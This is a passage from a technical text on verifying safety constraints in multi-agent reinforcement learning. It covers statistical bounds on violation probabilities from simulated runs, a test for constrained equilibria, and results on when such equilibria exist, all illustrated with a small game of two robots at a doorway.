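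The definition can miss violations that exist only in the joint action. Suppose each doorway robot Goes with half of its feasible memories. If the memories come from a shared coin that gives the robots opposite roles, they never Go together. If the memories are independent, both Go a quarter of the time. If both robots remember the same signal and treat it as permission to Go, both Go half the time. Checking each robot separately can't distinguish these cases, because the violation rate is 50% in all three if the designers forbid Go and 0% in all three if they allow it.

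The worst agent's share is also not an upper bound on the chance that at least one agent fails. In the larger box-pushing task, the worst share is 1.73%. If we treat the shares as probabilities and both agents fail that often, the chance that at least one fails is between 1.73% and 3.46%, depending on how often they fail together. With ten such agents that fail independently, it would be about 16%. The sum of the agents' shares would be a valid upper bound, by the same union bound that Farooq and Iqbal use for pairs of drones.

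Marzari and colleagues use the same agent-by-agent definition in their survey, but they say it is an open question when such checks are enough to guarantee a team's safety. They also point out that agents may coordinate through their memories and that no one has settled how verification should account for this. Agents with competing goals would need a different definition, because each may exploit the others' behaviour.

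For the doorway robots, a joint check would have to sample pairs of memories that can occur at the same moment in the same run. A classifier trained on each robot's memories separately can't identify those pairs, because it would accept two memories that are each feasible but never occur together.

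## Estimating violations from test runs

Engineers who have only a simulator can estimate a violation probability by running the agents many times and counting the violations. Each run gives one yes-or-no result, so the number of runs they need doesn't depend on how many agents or states the game has. In exchange, they have to accept a small chance that the result is wrong. The procedure has five steps:

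1. Freeze the policies. No agent learns during the test, and each one randomises exactly as it will in use.
2. Write down the distribution of starting states, the length of a run, what counts as a violation, the number of runs $n$ and the acceptable error rate $\delta$.
3. Draw independent runs. Each one gets a new starting state and new random numbers, and the agents' memories start empty.
4. Count the runs with a violation, and call this number $k$.
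5. Calculate an upper confidence bound, and accept the policy only if the bound is within the budget.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give the bound for step 5:

$$\bar q=\max\{\,q:\ \Pr[\text{at most } k \text{ violations in } n \text{ runs}\mid q]\ge\delta\,\}$$

The upper bound is the highest violation probability that would still give at least a $\delta$ chance of seeing as few violations as the test runs produced, or fewer. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the bound is at or above the true probability in at least 95% of tests.

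The average crash rate in a test can fall within the budget even when the policy's true crash rate exceeds it. Suppose a policy crashes in 6% of runs and the budget is 5%. In a test of 100 runs, the average falls within the budget about 44% of the time, while the upper bound on the crash rate does so only about 1.5% of the time.

The same calculation applies to the drone networks in the previous section, which collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, or about 20 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the upper bound on the collision probability is about 0.29%, well below the 1% limit.

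### How many runs are enough

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average $\hat q$ is far from the true probability $q$:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat q-q|\ge\epsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the formula behind RNN-ProVe's sample sizes in the previous section. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it gives $\ln(2/0.05)/(2\times 0.01^2)$, or 18,445 runs. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, instead recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin. The upper bound in step 5 is the one-sided version of this interval.

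A margin of 0.01 is far too wide for a budget of 0.001. For small budgets, it is easier to calculate how many runs without a violation would be convincing evidence that the policy meets the budget. If the true violation probability were 0.001 or more, $n$ runs would all be safe with probability at most $0.999^n$. This falls to 0.05 at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, so 2,995 safe runs show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is below 0.001. The number of safe runs needed is roughly 3 divided by the budget. A budget of 0.05 needs 59, and a budget of one in a million needs about 3 million.

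Expected costs are harder to test, because a rare, very large cost may never appear in the sample. If an action costs 1,000 with probability 0.001, there is a 61% chance that this cost never appears in 500 runs. Budde and colleagues computed textbook normal intervals from 500 runs of a model with a rare, high value, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A reliable upper bound on the expected cost requires a known maximum cost per run. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality is proportional to the range of possible costs.

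### Leaving some slack

The half-and-half doorway policy has a crash probability of exactly 0.05, so it meets a 5% budget, but sampling can't reliably show this. The policy passes a test only if the 95% upper bound on its crash probability is at or below 0.05. Because 0.05 is also the true value, this happens in at most 5% of tests. More runs bring the bound closer to 0.05 but don't improve the chance of passing.

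A policy with a violation rate just under the budget can pass, but it needs many runs. The table shows roughly how many runs give a 90% chance of passing a 5% budget at 95% confidence.

| True crash probability | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 150 |
| 0.025 | 500 |
| 0.04 | 3,800 |
| 0.045 | 16,000 |
| 0.05 | No number is enough |

Halving the distance between a policy's violation probability and the budget roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so a sensible target during training is half the budget or less. For tests that allow no violations, the target should be even lower. With a budget of 0.001, a policy whose violation probability is 0.0001 still has a 26% chance of at least one violation in 2,995 runs. Allowing one violation makes this policy more likely to pass but raises the number of runs to about 4,740.

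A failed test doesn't prove that the policy is over budget. Budde and colleagues answer "yes" if the whole confidence interval is within the budget, "no" if the whole interval is outside it, and "unknown" otherwise. Another option is a sequential test with an indifference region, a small range around the budget in which the test may give either answer.

### Mistakes that invalidate the bound

Adding runs after an inconclusive test until the policy passes makes a wrong pass more likely. For a 5% crash budget, the policy passes with no crashes in 59 runs, at most one in 93, two in 124 or three in 153. Each test is valid if the engineers choose it in advance. If they start with the shortest and add runs to reach the next after each failure, a policy with a crash rate of exactly 5% passes at some point with a probability of about 11%, above the 5% limit for a single test.

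In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove that standard intervals recalculated after every run can be certain to exclude the true value at some point. They found this mistake in most of the earlier methods they reviewed. It also affects common software. Of the ten tools that Budde and colleagues surveyed, only two use a sound method by default when the user specifies the precision and lets the tool choose the number of runs. Engineers can avoid the problem by fixing the number of runs in advance or by dividing the error rate among planned checks, so that a 5% rate over four checks allows 1.25% for each. They can also use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with the stated confidence, however long the test lasts.

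Choosing the best of many training checkpoints causes a similar error. If 20 checkpoints are equally safe and each has an independent 95% bound, all 20 bounds hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The lowest bound can therefore be wrong up to 64% of the time. Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 20 plans for a simulated robot hand turning an egg. They wanted 80% confidence, but the uncorrected bound for the selected plan fell short of that over 500 repetitions. Their correction for $m$ candidates with independent runs replaces $\delta$ with

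$$\bar\delta=1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

If the candidates share starting states or random seeds, the correction is $\delta/m$, which is slightly stricter. With 20 checkpoints, $\delta/m$ is 0.0025, and showing a violation probability below 0.001 takes 5,989 safe runs per checkpoint. Choosing a checkpoint with one set of runs and testing only that checkpoint on a fresh set usually takes fewer runs, and the test needs no correction.

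When one policy has $m$ constraints, using an error rate of $\delta/m$ for each also makes all the reported bounds hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. With five constraints and a total error rate of 5%, each constraint gets 1%, which raises the number of safe runs required from 2,995 to 4,603. Engineers who only need to accept or reject the policy can test each constraint at 5% without this correction, provided they accept the policy only when every constraint passes. A policy that violates a constraint would then be accepted only if it passed the test for that constraint, which happens at most 5% of the time.

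The bound does not hold for agents that keep learning, because their early runs come from policies they no longer use. In *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, Belzner and Wirsing (2021) estimate safety during training to decide how strongly to penalise violations, but warn that these estimates may be unreliable. They therefore freeze the policy and test it separately. They start by treating every safety probability as equally plausible, update after each run, and stop once they are 98% confident that the policy does or does not meet the safety requirement, or after 1,000 runs if they are still undecided.

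That 98% is an average over the prior distribution, so it doesn't guarantee a 2% false acceptance rate for each policy. With a required safety probability of 0.85, for example, the test accepts a policy if its first 24 runs are all safe. A policy exactly at the limit passes this way with probability 0.85²⁴, or 2.02%, and can still pass later if one of those runs is unsafe.

Dependent runs make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose a team tests 30 room layouts 100 times each and sees no crash in 3,000 runs. If the layout alone determines whether the robots crash, the team has only 30 independent results. The 95% upper confidence bound on the crash probability is then 9.5%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent runs would give.

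The simulator may also differ from the real system. If the true violation probability exceeds the simulated one by at most $\alpha$, Vincent and colleagues show that adding $\alpha$ to the bound restores the guarantee. In the doorway game, suppose the simulator uses a crash chance of 0.16 when both robots Go, but the real chance is 0.20. The half-and-half policy then crashes with probability 0.05 in simulation and 0.0625 in reality, so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.0125. Because $\alpha$ is added however many runs are simulated, the bound cannot certify a budget smaller than $\alpha$.

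Finding $\alpha$ requires evidence from outside the simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a statistical bound on the gap between a model's next state and the average next state of the system it represents. An engineer must still work out how much these one-step errors could change the violation probability over a whole run.

### Searching for failures

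Random runs are an inefficient way to find rare violations, so testers often search for starting states that lead to them. One violating run refutes a requirement that a violation never happens. If the constraint instead limits the violation probability from every starting state, testers can run the policy repeatedly from a bad state and calculate a lower bound on the probability from that state. A search that finds no violations doesn't establish safety, because it may have missed the states that lead to them. The violation rate among the selected runs doesn't estimate the policy's overall violation probability, because the starting states were chosen to produce violations.

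Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use disagreement between agents to guide the search. Their method, DisQ, applies to agents trained by Q-learning, in which each agent $i$ has a network $Q_i$ that estimates the total future reward of each action from its observation $o_i$. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total. The value gap in a state measures how far apart their best estimates are:

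$$D(s)=\sum_{i<j}\Big|\max_{a}Q_i(o_i,a)-\max_{a}Q_j(o_j,a)\Big|$$

DisQ calculates the gap in the starting state and runs the test only if the gap exceeds a threshold. Gross and colleagues set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the gaps in 25 trial episodes, so the filter keeps about one random start in ten. Checking a start takes one calculation per agent and no simulation. In one selected start, two agents' estimates of the total reward were both about −40 but differed by 4.5, above the threshold of 3.79. The actual total reward for that episode was −83.

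They tested four environments:

- In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding.
- In Speaker Listener, one agent tells another which landmark to go to.
- In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid.
- In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals the knight.

This gave 16 configurations, counting five team sizes for Simple Spread and either one shared network or separate networks for the agents. Gross and colleagues compared random testing with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards. They ran each method with and without the filter, using a budget of 1,000 episodes repeated 25 times. A run counted as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5% under random testing. For some of the configurations, the table shows the share of executed runs that failed.

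| Environment and networks | Random | Random with filter | Genetic | Genetic with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Speaker Listener, shared | 5.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 18.2% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Coin Collector, separate | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
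| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

The filter raised the failure rate of random testing in 12 of the 16 configurations, but raised the genetic search's rate in only 8. Its clearest benefit is saving simulation time. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic search found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs with the filter and 2,691 in 25,000 runs without it. Random testing found 1,250 in 25,000 runs.

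The filter did not help in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward. With shared networks, 85% of the failures there had no large gap at any step. Even where the filter works, it misses many failures. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, only 22% of failures had a large gap at the start, and another 60% developed one later. The filter also needs well-trained value estimates. For a shared network partway through training, the failure rate was 5.0% in random testing but only 2.7% with the filter.

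Agents can also agree and still be unsafe. Suppose the doorway robots share a reward equal to the number that get through, and both always Go. If both have learned the correct value, 1.68, the gap is zero even though they crash in 16% of runs.

The definition of failure limits what the results can show about safety. It makes about 5% of random runs fail, however safe the agents are. In two-agent Simple Spread with a shared network, the agents collided in 22.1% of the low-reward runs, which count as failures, and in 15.9% of the others. Because low-reward runs are rare, about 93% of the runs with a collision did not count as failures.

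A collision constraint needs its own test, which counts collisions directly. Gross and colleagues note that testers can substitute such a criterion without changing the filter. If the search finds collisions and the engineers retrain the agents, they need fresh random runs to calculate the bound for the new policy.

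## Testing whether a constrained policy is an equilibrium

To show that the agents will keep to a joint policy, an engineer has to check that it is feasible and compare it with each agent's alternatives. When the game has a constraint, only some of those alternatives count.

A joint policy $\pi$ is a **constrained equilibrium** if it is feasible and

$$V_i^{\pi}\ \ge\ V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}\qquad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \pi_i' \text{ such that } (\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) \text{ is feasible}$$

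Unlike an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a constrained equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by switching to another policy that satisfies the constraint, however much it could gain by violating the constraint. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) uses the same definition for one-step games. Because these equilibria are generally hard to compute, the paper focuses on a subset called variational equilibria, which are the solutions of a single system of inequalities.

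When agents have individual constraints, the definition of equilibrium must also specify whose constraints a deviation has to satisfy. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak consider only the deviating agent's own constraints, while McMahan also excludes deviations that put another agent over budget. Suppose both doorway robots Go half the time and only the right robot has a 5% crash budget. Under Jaśkiewicz and Nowak's definition, the left robot can switch to always Going, so the policy is not an equilibrium. McMahan's definition excludes that switch because it puts the right robot over budget. The two definitions agree when the agents share a constraint.

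### The test

1. Check that the joint policy is feasible, using its induced Markov chain. If it isn't, it fails.
2. Choose one agent and fix the policies of all the others. The agent now faces a constrained Markov decision process.
3. Find the highest payoff that the agent can get without breaking the constraint.
4. Subtract the agent's current payoff to get its possible gain.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every agent, and report the largest gain as $\epsilon$.

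If $\epsilon$ is 0, the policy is a constrained equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, call $\epsilon$ the "Nash gap".

Step 3 is a linear program. Singh and Hemachandra (2012), in *A mathematical programming based characterization of Nash equilibria*, build their method on this fact. The variables are $x(s,a)$, the expected number of times that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, discounted if the game is:

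$$\begin{aligned}\max_{x\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s',a)=\eta(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'\\ & \sum_{s,a} c_j(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le\alpha_j\quad\text{for every budget } j\end{aligned}$$

Here $\eta$ is the distribution of starting states, and the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are averages over the other agents' choices. The equality requires the agent to choose an action in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. In an undiscounted game, the program leaves out terminal states. The solution also gives the agent's best policy, which chooses $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$.

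The usual method for Markov decision processes, which picks the best action in each state separately, generally fails here. A budget applies to the whole run, so how much of it an agent can use in one state depends on what it does in the others. The linear program handles all the states together. It also covers deviations that use memory, at least under the technical conditions in *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013), because an agent can then do as well with a randomised policy that depends only on the current state.

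### The doorway robots under a 5% budget

Suppose the robots share a crash budget of 5% and both Go half the time. The crash probability is exactly 0.05, so the policy is feasible, and each robot gets through with probability 0.825.

Now fix the right robot's policy, and let $x_g$ and $x_w$ be the expected numbers of times that the left robot chooses Go and Wait with both robots at the door. Each Go is worth ½ × 0.84 + ½ × 1 = 0.92 and causes a crash with probability ½ × 0.16 = 0.08. Each Wait is worth ½ × 0.80 = 0.4 when the right robot Goes. It also leads back to the same choice with probability ½ × 0.8 = 0.4, so $x_g+x_w=1+0.4x_w$. The program is

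$$\max\ 0.92x_g+0.4x_w\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_g+0.6x_w=1,\quad 0.08x_g\le 0.05,\quad x_g,x_w\ge 0$$

The optimum is $x_g=x_w=0.625$, which gives a payoff of 0.825. The left robot already gets this payoff, so it cannot gain by deviating. The same holds for the right robot by symmetry, so half-and-half is a constrained equilibrium.

The result is easy to check by hand. Substituting the equality into the payoff gives

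$$0.92x_g+0.4x_w=\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{19}{6}\times 0.08x_g$$

Against a robot that Goes half the time, a policy's payoff is therefore always 2/3 plus 19/6 times its crash probability. A policy that crashes in at most 5% of runs has a payoff of at most 2/3 + 19/6 × 0.05 = 0.825.

A feasible policy can still fail the test. If both robots Go with probability 0.4, they crash in only 3.6% of runs, and each gets through with probability 0.796. But one robot can use the rest of the budget by Going with probability 0.65, which raises its payoff to 0.866, so the policy fails with $\epsilon$ = 0.070.

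Rounding errors or imperfect training can leave a policy slightly over budget, so it helps to report the excess as well as $\epsilon$. *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games* (Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2022) distinguishes an "ε-equilibrium", which meets every budget, from an "approximate equilibrium", which may exceed each budget by up to ε. If both doorway robots choose Go with probability 0.51, they crash in 5.15% of runs. No feasible deviation gains anything, so this is an approximate equilibrium for ε = 0.002, but it is not an ε-equilibrium for any ε.

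For games too large for the linear program, an engineer can train one agent against frozen copies of the others. Any feasible improvement the agent finds is a lower bound on $\epsilon$. If it finds none, one may still exist.

### What stops an agent from breaking the constraint?

Without the constraint, half-and-half fails the test. By always Going, the left robot gains 0.095 and raises the crash probability to 0.08.

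The test therefore assumes that something prevents infeasible deviations, such as locked software, a device that blocks unsafe actions, or an owner who insists on the limit. If the constraint exists only in the specification, nothing stops the robots from exceeding it, and the engineer should run the test without the budget. A penalty for crashing could also work. By the formula above, a penalty of 19/6 per crash, about 3.2 times the value of getting through, would exactly cancel the gain.

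Violations of a limit on an average are also hard to detect. Suppose the left robot raises its Go probability from 0.5 to 0.6. This raises its payoff to 0.848 and the crash probability to 0.057. An inspector who counts crashes and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 8,400 runs for a 90% chance of detecting the change. If the inspector can record the robot's choices at the door, about 210 choices are enough.

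### When a constrained equilibrium exists

Some constrained games have no equilibrium, so no candidate policy can pass the test. Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example in which two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and want their own number to be as low as possible. Each player's constraint is that the other player's number must be at least 0.5. In a feasible pair, both numbers are at least 0.5, but either player can then drop to 0 without breaking its own constraint, so no feasible pair is an equilibrium. If both constraints applied to both players, the pair (0.5, 0.5) would be an equilibrium.

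Two classic theorems for one-step games rule out such cases in different ways, and both also require well-behaved payoffs. Debreu's 1952 theorem allows individual constraints but requires every player to have a feasible reply whatever the others do. The example violates this condition because a player has no feasible reply when the other chooses a number below 0.5. Rosen's 1965 theorem drops this requirement for shared constraints but requires the feasible set to be jointly convex, meaning that averaging two feasible joint strategies always gives another feasible one.

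The doorway game with a 5% budget isn't jointly convex. If one robot always Goes and the other Goes with probability 5/16, the crash probability is exactly 5%, whichever robot always Goes. Averaging these two arrangements makes both robots Go with probability 21/32, which raises the crash probability to 7.6%, over the budget. Debreu's requirement still holds, because a robot that always Waits never crashes.

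For Markov games with finitely many states and actions, Altman and Shwartz proved that an equilibrium exists in policies that depend only on the current state, provided that the **Slater condition** holds. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak state it as follows: for every combination of such policies, each agent $i$ must have a policy $\pi_i'$ of its own that leaves some of every budget unused:

$$V_i^{c_j}(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})<\alpha_{i,j}\qquad\text{for every constraint } j \text{ of agent } i$$

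Their own theorem extends the result to games with countably many states. Both results cover discounted games, and Altman and Shwartz's also covers long-run averages. The doorway game uses undiscounted totals, which *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2023) covers. That paper also assumes the Slater condition, and it requires a single upper bound on the expected length of a run under all policies. The call-offs ensure that this bound exists, and always Waiting satisfies the Slater condition for any positive crash budget.

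The slack matters because the proofs need a joint policy in which every agent is playing a best response, and the theorems that guarantee one apply only if a small change in the other agents' policies can't suddenly remove an agent's options. With a crash budget of 0, it can: the left robot can do anything if the right robot never Goes, but can never Go if the right robot Goes with probability 0.001.

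The Slater condition is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. It fails in the doorway game with a budget of 0, since no policy has a crash probability below 0, but the game still has an equilibrium in which the left robot always Goes and the right robot always Waits. The left robot cannot do better because it already gets through for certain, and the right robot cannot switch because any chance of Going would put it over budget.

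Jaśkiewicz and Nowak remark that approximate equilibria don't need the Slater condition. In a finite game where every agent can always stay within its budgets, raising all the budgets by ε creates the slack that the condition requires. The game with the larger budgets therefore has an equilibrium. This equilibrium exceeds the original budgets by at most ε, and no agent can gain from a deviation that the original budgets allow.

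Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that a game with shared constraints has an equilibrium if any joint strategy is feasible, without Debreu's or Rosen's requirement. Their proof assumes that each player's payoff and each constraint function are concave in that player's own strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. It also assumes that, wherever a constraint is exactly met, each player can move in a direction that loosens all such constraints at once.

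One example requires the product $(x_1-½)(x_2-½)$ to lie between 1/111 and 1/11. The feasible set isn't jointly convex because it has two separate pieces, one where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above ½ and one where both are below. If player 1 chooses ½, player 2 has no feasible reply. The new theorem applies to this example, but neither of the classic theorems does.

In the proof, the players respond one after another. If they all switched to their best responses at once, the result could be infeasible, just as two doorway robots could each Go safely alone but not together. The theorem covers one-step games. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave Markov games to future work because payoffs and constraints there need not be concave in an agent's policy. In the doorway game, for example, halving the left robot's Go probability from 1 to ½ against a robot that Goes half the time lowers the crash probability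 from 0.08 to 0.05 instead of halving it to 0.04.

### Correlated policies under a constraint

Agents can satisfy a constraint more easily by following a shared signal than by choosing independently. In *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) define an equilibrium for games with such a signal, considering only deviations that satisfy the constraint. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the feasible set of distributions over joint actions is closed, bounded and convex. A limit on expected cost in a one-step game produces such a set, as long as some distribution meets the limit.

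A constraint can make a policy an equilibrium when it otherwise would not be one. Boufous and colleagues use the game of Chicken as an example. Two peaceful players get 8 each. If one turns aggressive, it gets 10 and the other gets 3, and if both are aggressive, both get 0. Two peaceful players are not in equilibrium, because either gains 2 by turning aggressive. If a constraint requires an expected total payoff of at least 16, they are in equilibrium, because any deviation would violate the constraint.

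With correlated policies, the test result also depends on how an agent may deviate. In the basic definition of Boufous and colleagues, a deviating agent sees its signal and responds according to a fixed rule. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* also lets an agent randomise after seeing its recommendation. In a weak correlated equilibrium, better known as a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent must decide whether to follow the signal before seeing it. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that such equilibria exist in constrained discounted games under a slightly stronger version of the Slater condition.

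These definitions lead to different results for the doorway robots' shared coin, which gives each robot a payoff of 0.90. The table shows the results for a shared crash budget of 5%.

| How a robot may deviate | Best feasible payoff from deviating | Is the coin an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| By a fixed rule, after seeing the coin | Less than 0.90 | Yes |
| At random, after seeing the coin | 0.9125 | No |
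| Only before seeing the coin | 0.825 | Yes |

A robot that always Goes when the coin tells it to Wait would earn 0.92, but it would raise the crash probability to 0.08, which exceeds the 5% budget. A robot that can randomise could disobey the Wait instruction with probability 0.625, which uses exactly the 5% budget and gains 0.0125. A robot that ignores the coin from the start faces another robot that Goes half the time, so the earlier linear program gives its best payoff. Without a budget, the coin is not an equilibrium under any of the three definitions, because always Going earns 0.92.

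The linear program can test correlated policies if each state also records the agent's recommendation. Finding a constrained correlated equilibrium is much harder. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* proves that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete, so it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Earlier work had shown only that finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard. The new result holds for two players, and even if every player always has a safe deviation.

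The idea behind the proof is to use constraints to cancel the benefit of correlation. Take two players with opposite payoffs, $A=-B$, and require player 1 to choose each action as often as player 2 does. Call these shared frequencies $h$. Player 1's only feasible deviation is to play $h$ independently of the signal, while player 2 can deviate to any frequencies $y$. Adding the two players' equilibrium conditions cancels every term that depends on how their actions are correlated, and leaves

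$$h^{\top}Bh\ \ge\ h^{\top}By\qquad\text{for every } y$$

So $h$ is a best response to itself, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. A suitable choice of $B$ encodes a game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find.

Constraints aren't the only source of difficulty, since the same hardness arises without a safety budget. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves it for approximate correlated equilibria in games where each player's strategies form a polytope. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves it for coarse correlated equilibria that depend only on the current state, even in two-player Markov games where each player has two actions and only one player influences the next state.

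Singh and Hemachandra combine the agents' linear programs into one optimisation problem for two classes of constrained games: those in which one player controls all the transitions, and those in which each player has its own independent state. The global minima of this problem correspond exactly to the equilibria in state-dependent policies. The problem usually isn't convex, so a general-purpose solver can stop at a local minimum that isn't an equilibrium.

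### Anytime constraints

Under an anytime constraint, a deviation is infeasible if it has any chance of pushing the accumulated cost over budget. McMahan proves that a correlated equilibrium under such constraints exists exactly when a feasible joint policy exists. An equilibrium in independent policies exists if some combination of independent policies is feasible. These results do not require a Slater condition.

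Deciding whether a feasible joint policy exists is NP-hard even with one state, two joint actions and costs that are known whole numbers, because the partition problem is a special case. Suppose two robots have to carry six parcels weighing 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1 kg. At each step, the team chooses which robot carries the next parcel, and each robot can carry at most 5 kg in total. A feasible policy exists only if the parcels divide into two groups of equal weight. Here they do, as 3 + 2 and 1 + 1 + 2 + 1, but no known method answers this question efficiently for long lists of large numbers.

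McMahan's algorithm first builds a **feasibility tree**:

1. Start with a node for the first step, the starting state and total costs of zero.
2. At each node, add every joint action that cannot break a budget immediately.
3. Below each action, add a node for every possible combination of next state and new total costs.
4. Continue to the end of the run. Mark nodes that reach the end as true, and nodes that run out of actions earlier as false.
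5. Work backwards. An action is true if all the nodes below it are true, and a node is true if at least one of its actions is.

If the starting node is false, no feasible policy exists. Step 5 catches actions that are within budget now but leave no feasible way to continue. For example, an agent with a budget of 3 cannot spend 2 at the first step if the second step is certain to require another 2.

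The true part of the tree defines a new game in which each state includes the total costs so far and the agents can use only the true joint actions. This replaces the budget with a list of permitted joint actions in each state. The list can't always be split into separate lists for each agent. For example, in the doorway game with an anytime crash budget of 0, each robot can Go or Wait, but they can't both Go.

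The algorithm solves the new game backwards from the last step, with one linear program per state. If $X$ is the set of permitted joint actions and $u_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s reward plus its expected future payoff, the program looks for probabilities $\sigma(a)\ge 0$ such that

$$\sum_{a\in X}\sigma(a)\big[u_i(a)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } a_i',\qquad \sum_{a\in X}\sigma(a)=1$$

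Forbidden joint actions have a payoff of minus infinity, so the program ignores any deviation that might lead to one. The resulting policy remains an equilibrium after an unexpected action if that action was feasible.

Ignoring those deviations can also make very poor policies stable. Suppose that at each step a shared signal tells only the left robot to Go with probability 0.01, only the right robot with probability 0.01, and neither with probability 0.98. Each robot gets through with a probability of only about 0.08, but neither can safely Go without a signal, because the other might be Going at the same moment. This policy satisfies the program, which has no objective. An engineer can add one, such as maximizing the agents' total payoff, and in the doorway game that rules out this policy.

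The running time depends mainly on how many cost totals can occur. For $n$ agents, $H$ steps and $d$-bit costs, there are at most $(H\times 2^{d+1})^n$ combinations of totals. With two agents and ten steps, this bound is 25,600 for 3-bit costs but about 4 × 10¹⁴ for 20-bit costs. The algorithm is therefore practical when costs are small whole numbers and agents are few.

For more precise costs, McMahan rounds each one down to a multiple of $\epsilon/H$. The agents then underestimate their total costs and can exceed their budgets by up to $\epsilon$. With ten steps and an allowed excess of 0.1, costs are rounded down to multiples of 0.01. No agent can gain from a deviation that meets the original budgets, because the rounded game also permits it. The method runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of agents if no single cost is too large compared with the budget. An engineer who can't accept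 any excess can lower the budget by $\epsilon$ before running the algorithm, but this may leave no feasible policy.

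## One small game with and without constraints

The doorway game is small enough to solve exactly under several kinds of constraint. Comparing the solutions shows how each constraint hurts the robots and sometimes also helps them.

Suppose that whenever both robots are at the door, the left one Goes with probability $p$ and the right one with probability $q$. Both Wait with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, and after a joint Wait they face the same choice again with probability 0.8. On average they face it $1/D$ times, where

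$$D=1-0.8(1-p)(1-q)$$

The crash probability $C$ and the two payoffs are then

$$C=\frac{0.16pq}{D},\qquad V_L=\frac{0.84pq+p(1-q)+0.8(1-p)q}{D},\qquad V_R=\frac{0.84pq+0.8p(1-q)+(1-p)q}{D}$$

The table applies these formulas to six cases. The total is the expected number of robots that get through.

| Rule | Go probabilities (left, right) | Left gets through | Right gets through | Total | Crash probability |
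|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1, 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.68 | 0.16 |
| Shared 5% budget, equal roles | ½, ½ | 0.825 | 0.825 | 1.65 | 0.05 |
| Shared 5% budget, right robot yields | 1, 5/16 | 0.95 | 0.8125 | 1.7625 | 0.05 |
| Each robot within 5% whatever the other does | 5/16, 5/16 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 1.508 | 0.025 |
| No crash allowed, right robot yields | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 0 |
| No crash allowed, shared coin | The coin picks who Goes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0 |

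In each row, neither robot can gain by changing only its own policy within the rule for that row.

### Where the totals come from

If exactly one robot Goes first, 1.8 robots get through on average, because the first passes for certain and the other follows with probability 0.8. Two things lower this figure. If both robots Go at once, the average is only 1.68. If the task ends while both are Waiting, nobody gets through. With $B$ for the probability that the robots ever Go at the same time, and $E$ for the probability that the call-off comes while both are Waiting,

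$$\text{total}=1.8-0.12B-1.8E$$

Without a constraint, both robots Go immediately, so $B=1$ and $E=0$. A 5% crash budget limits $B$ to $0.05/0.16 = 5/16$, so the loss due to Going together falls from 0.12 to 0.0375. If one robot always Goes, there is no other loss, and the total rises to 1.7625.

When both robots Go half the time, $B$ is still 5/16, but now they sometimes Wait for each other. The task ends during such a Wait in 1/16 of runs, which lowers the total by 0.1125 to 1.65.

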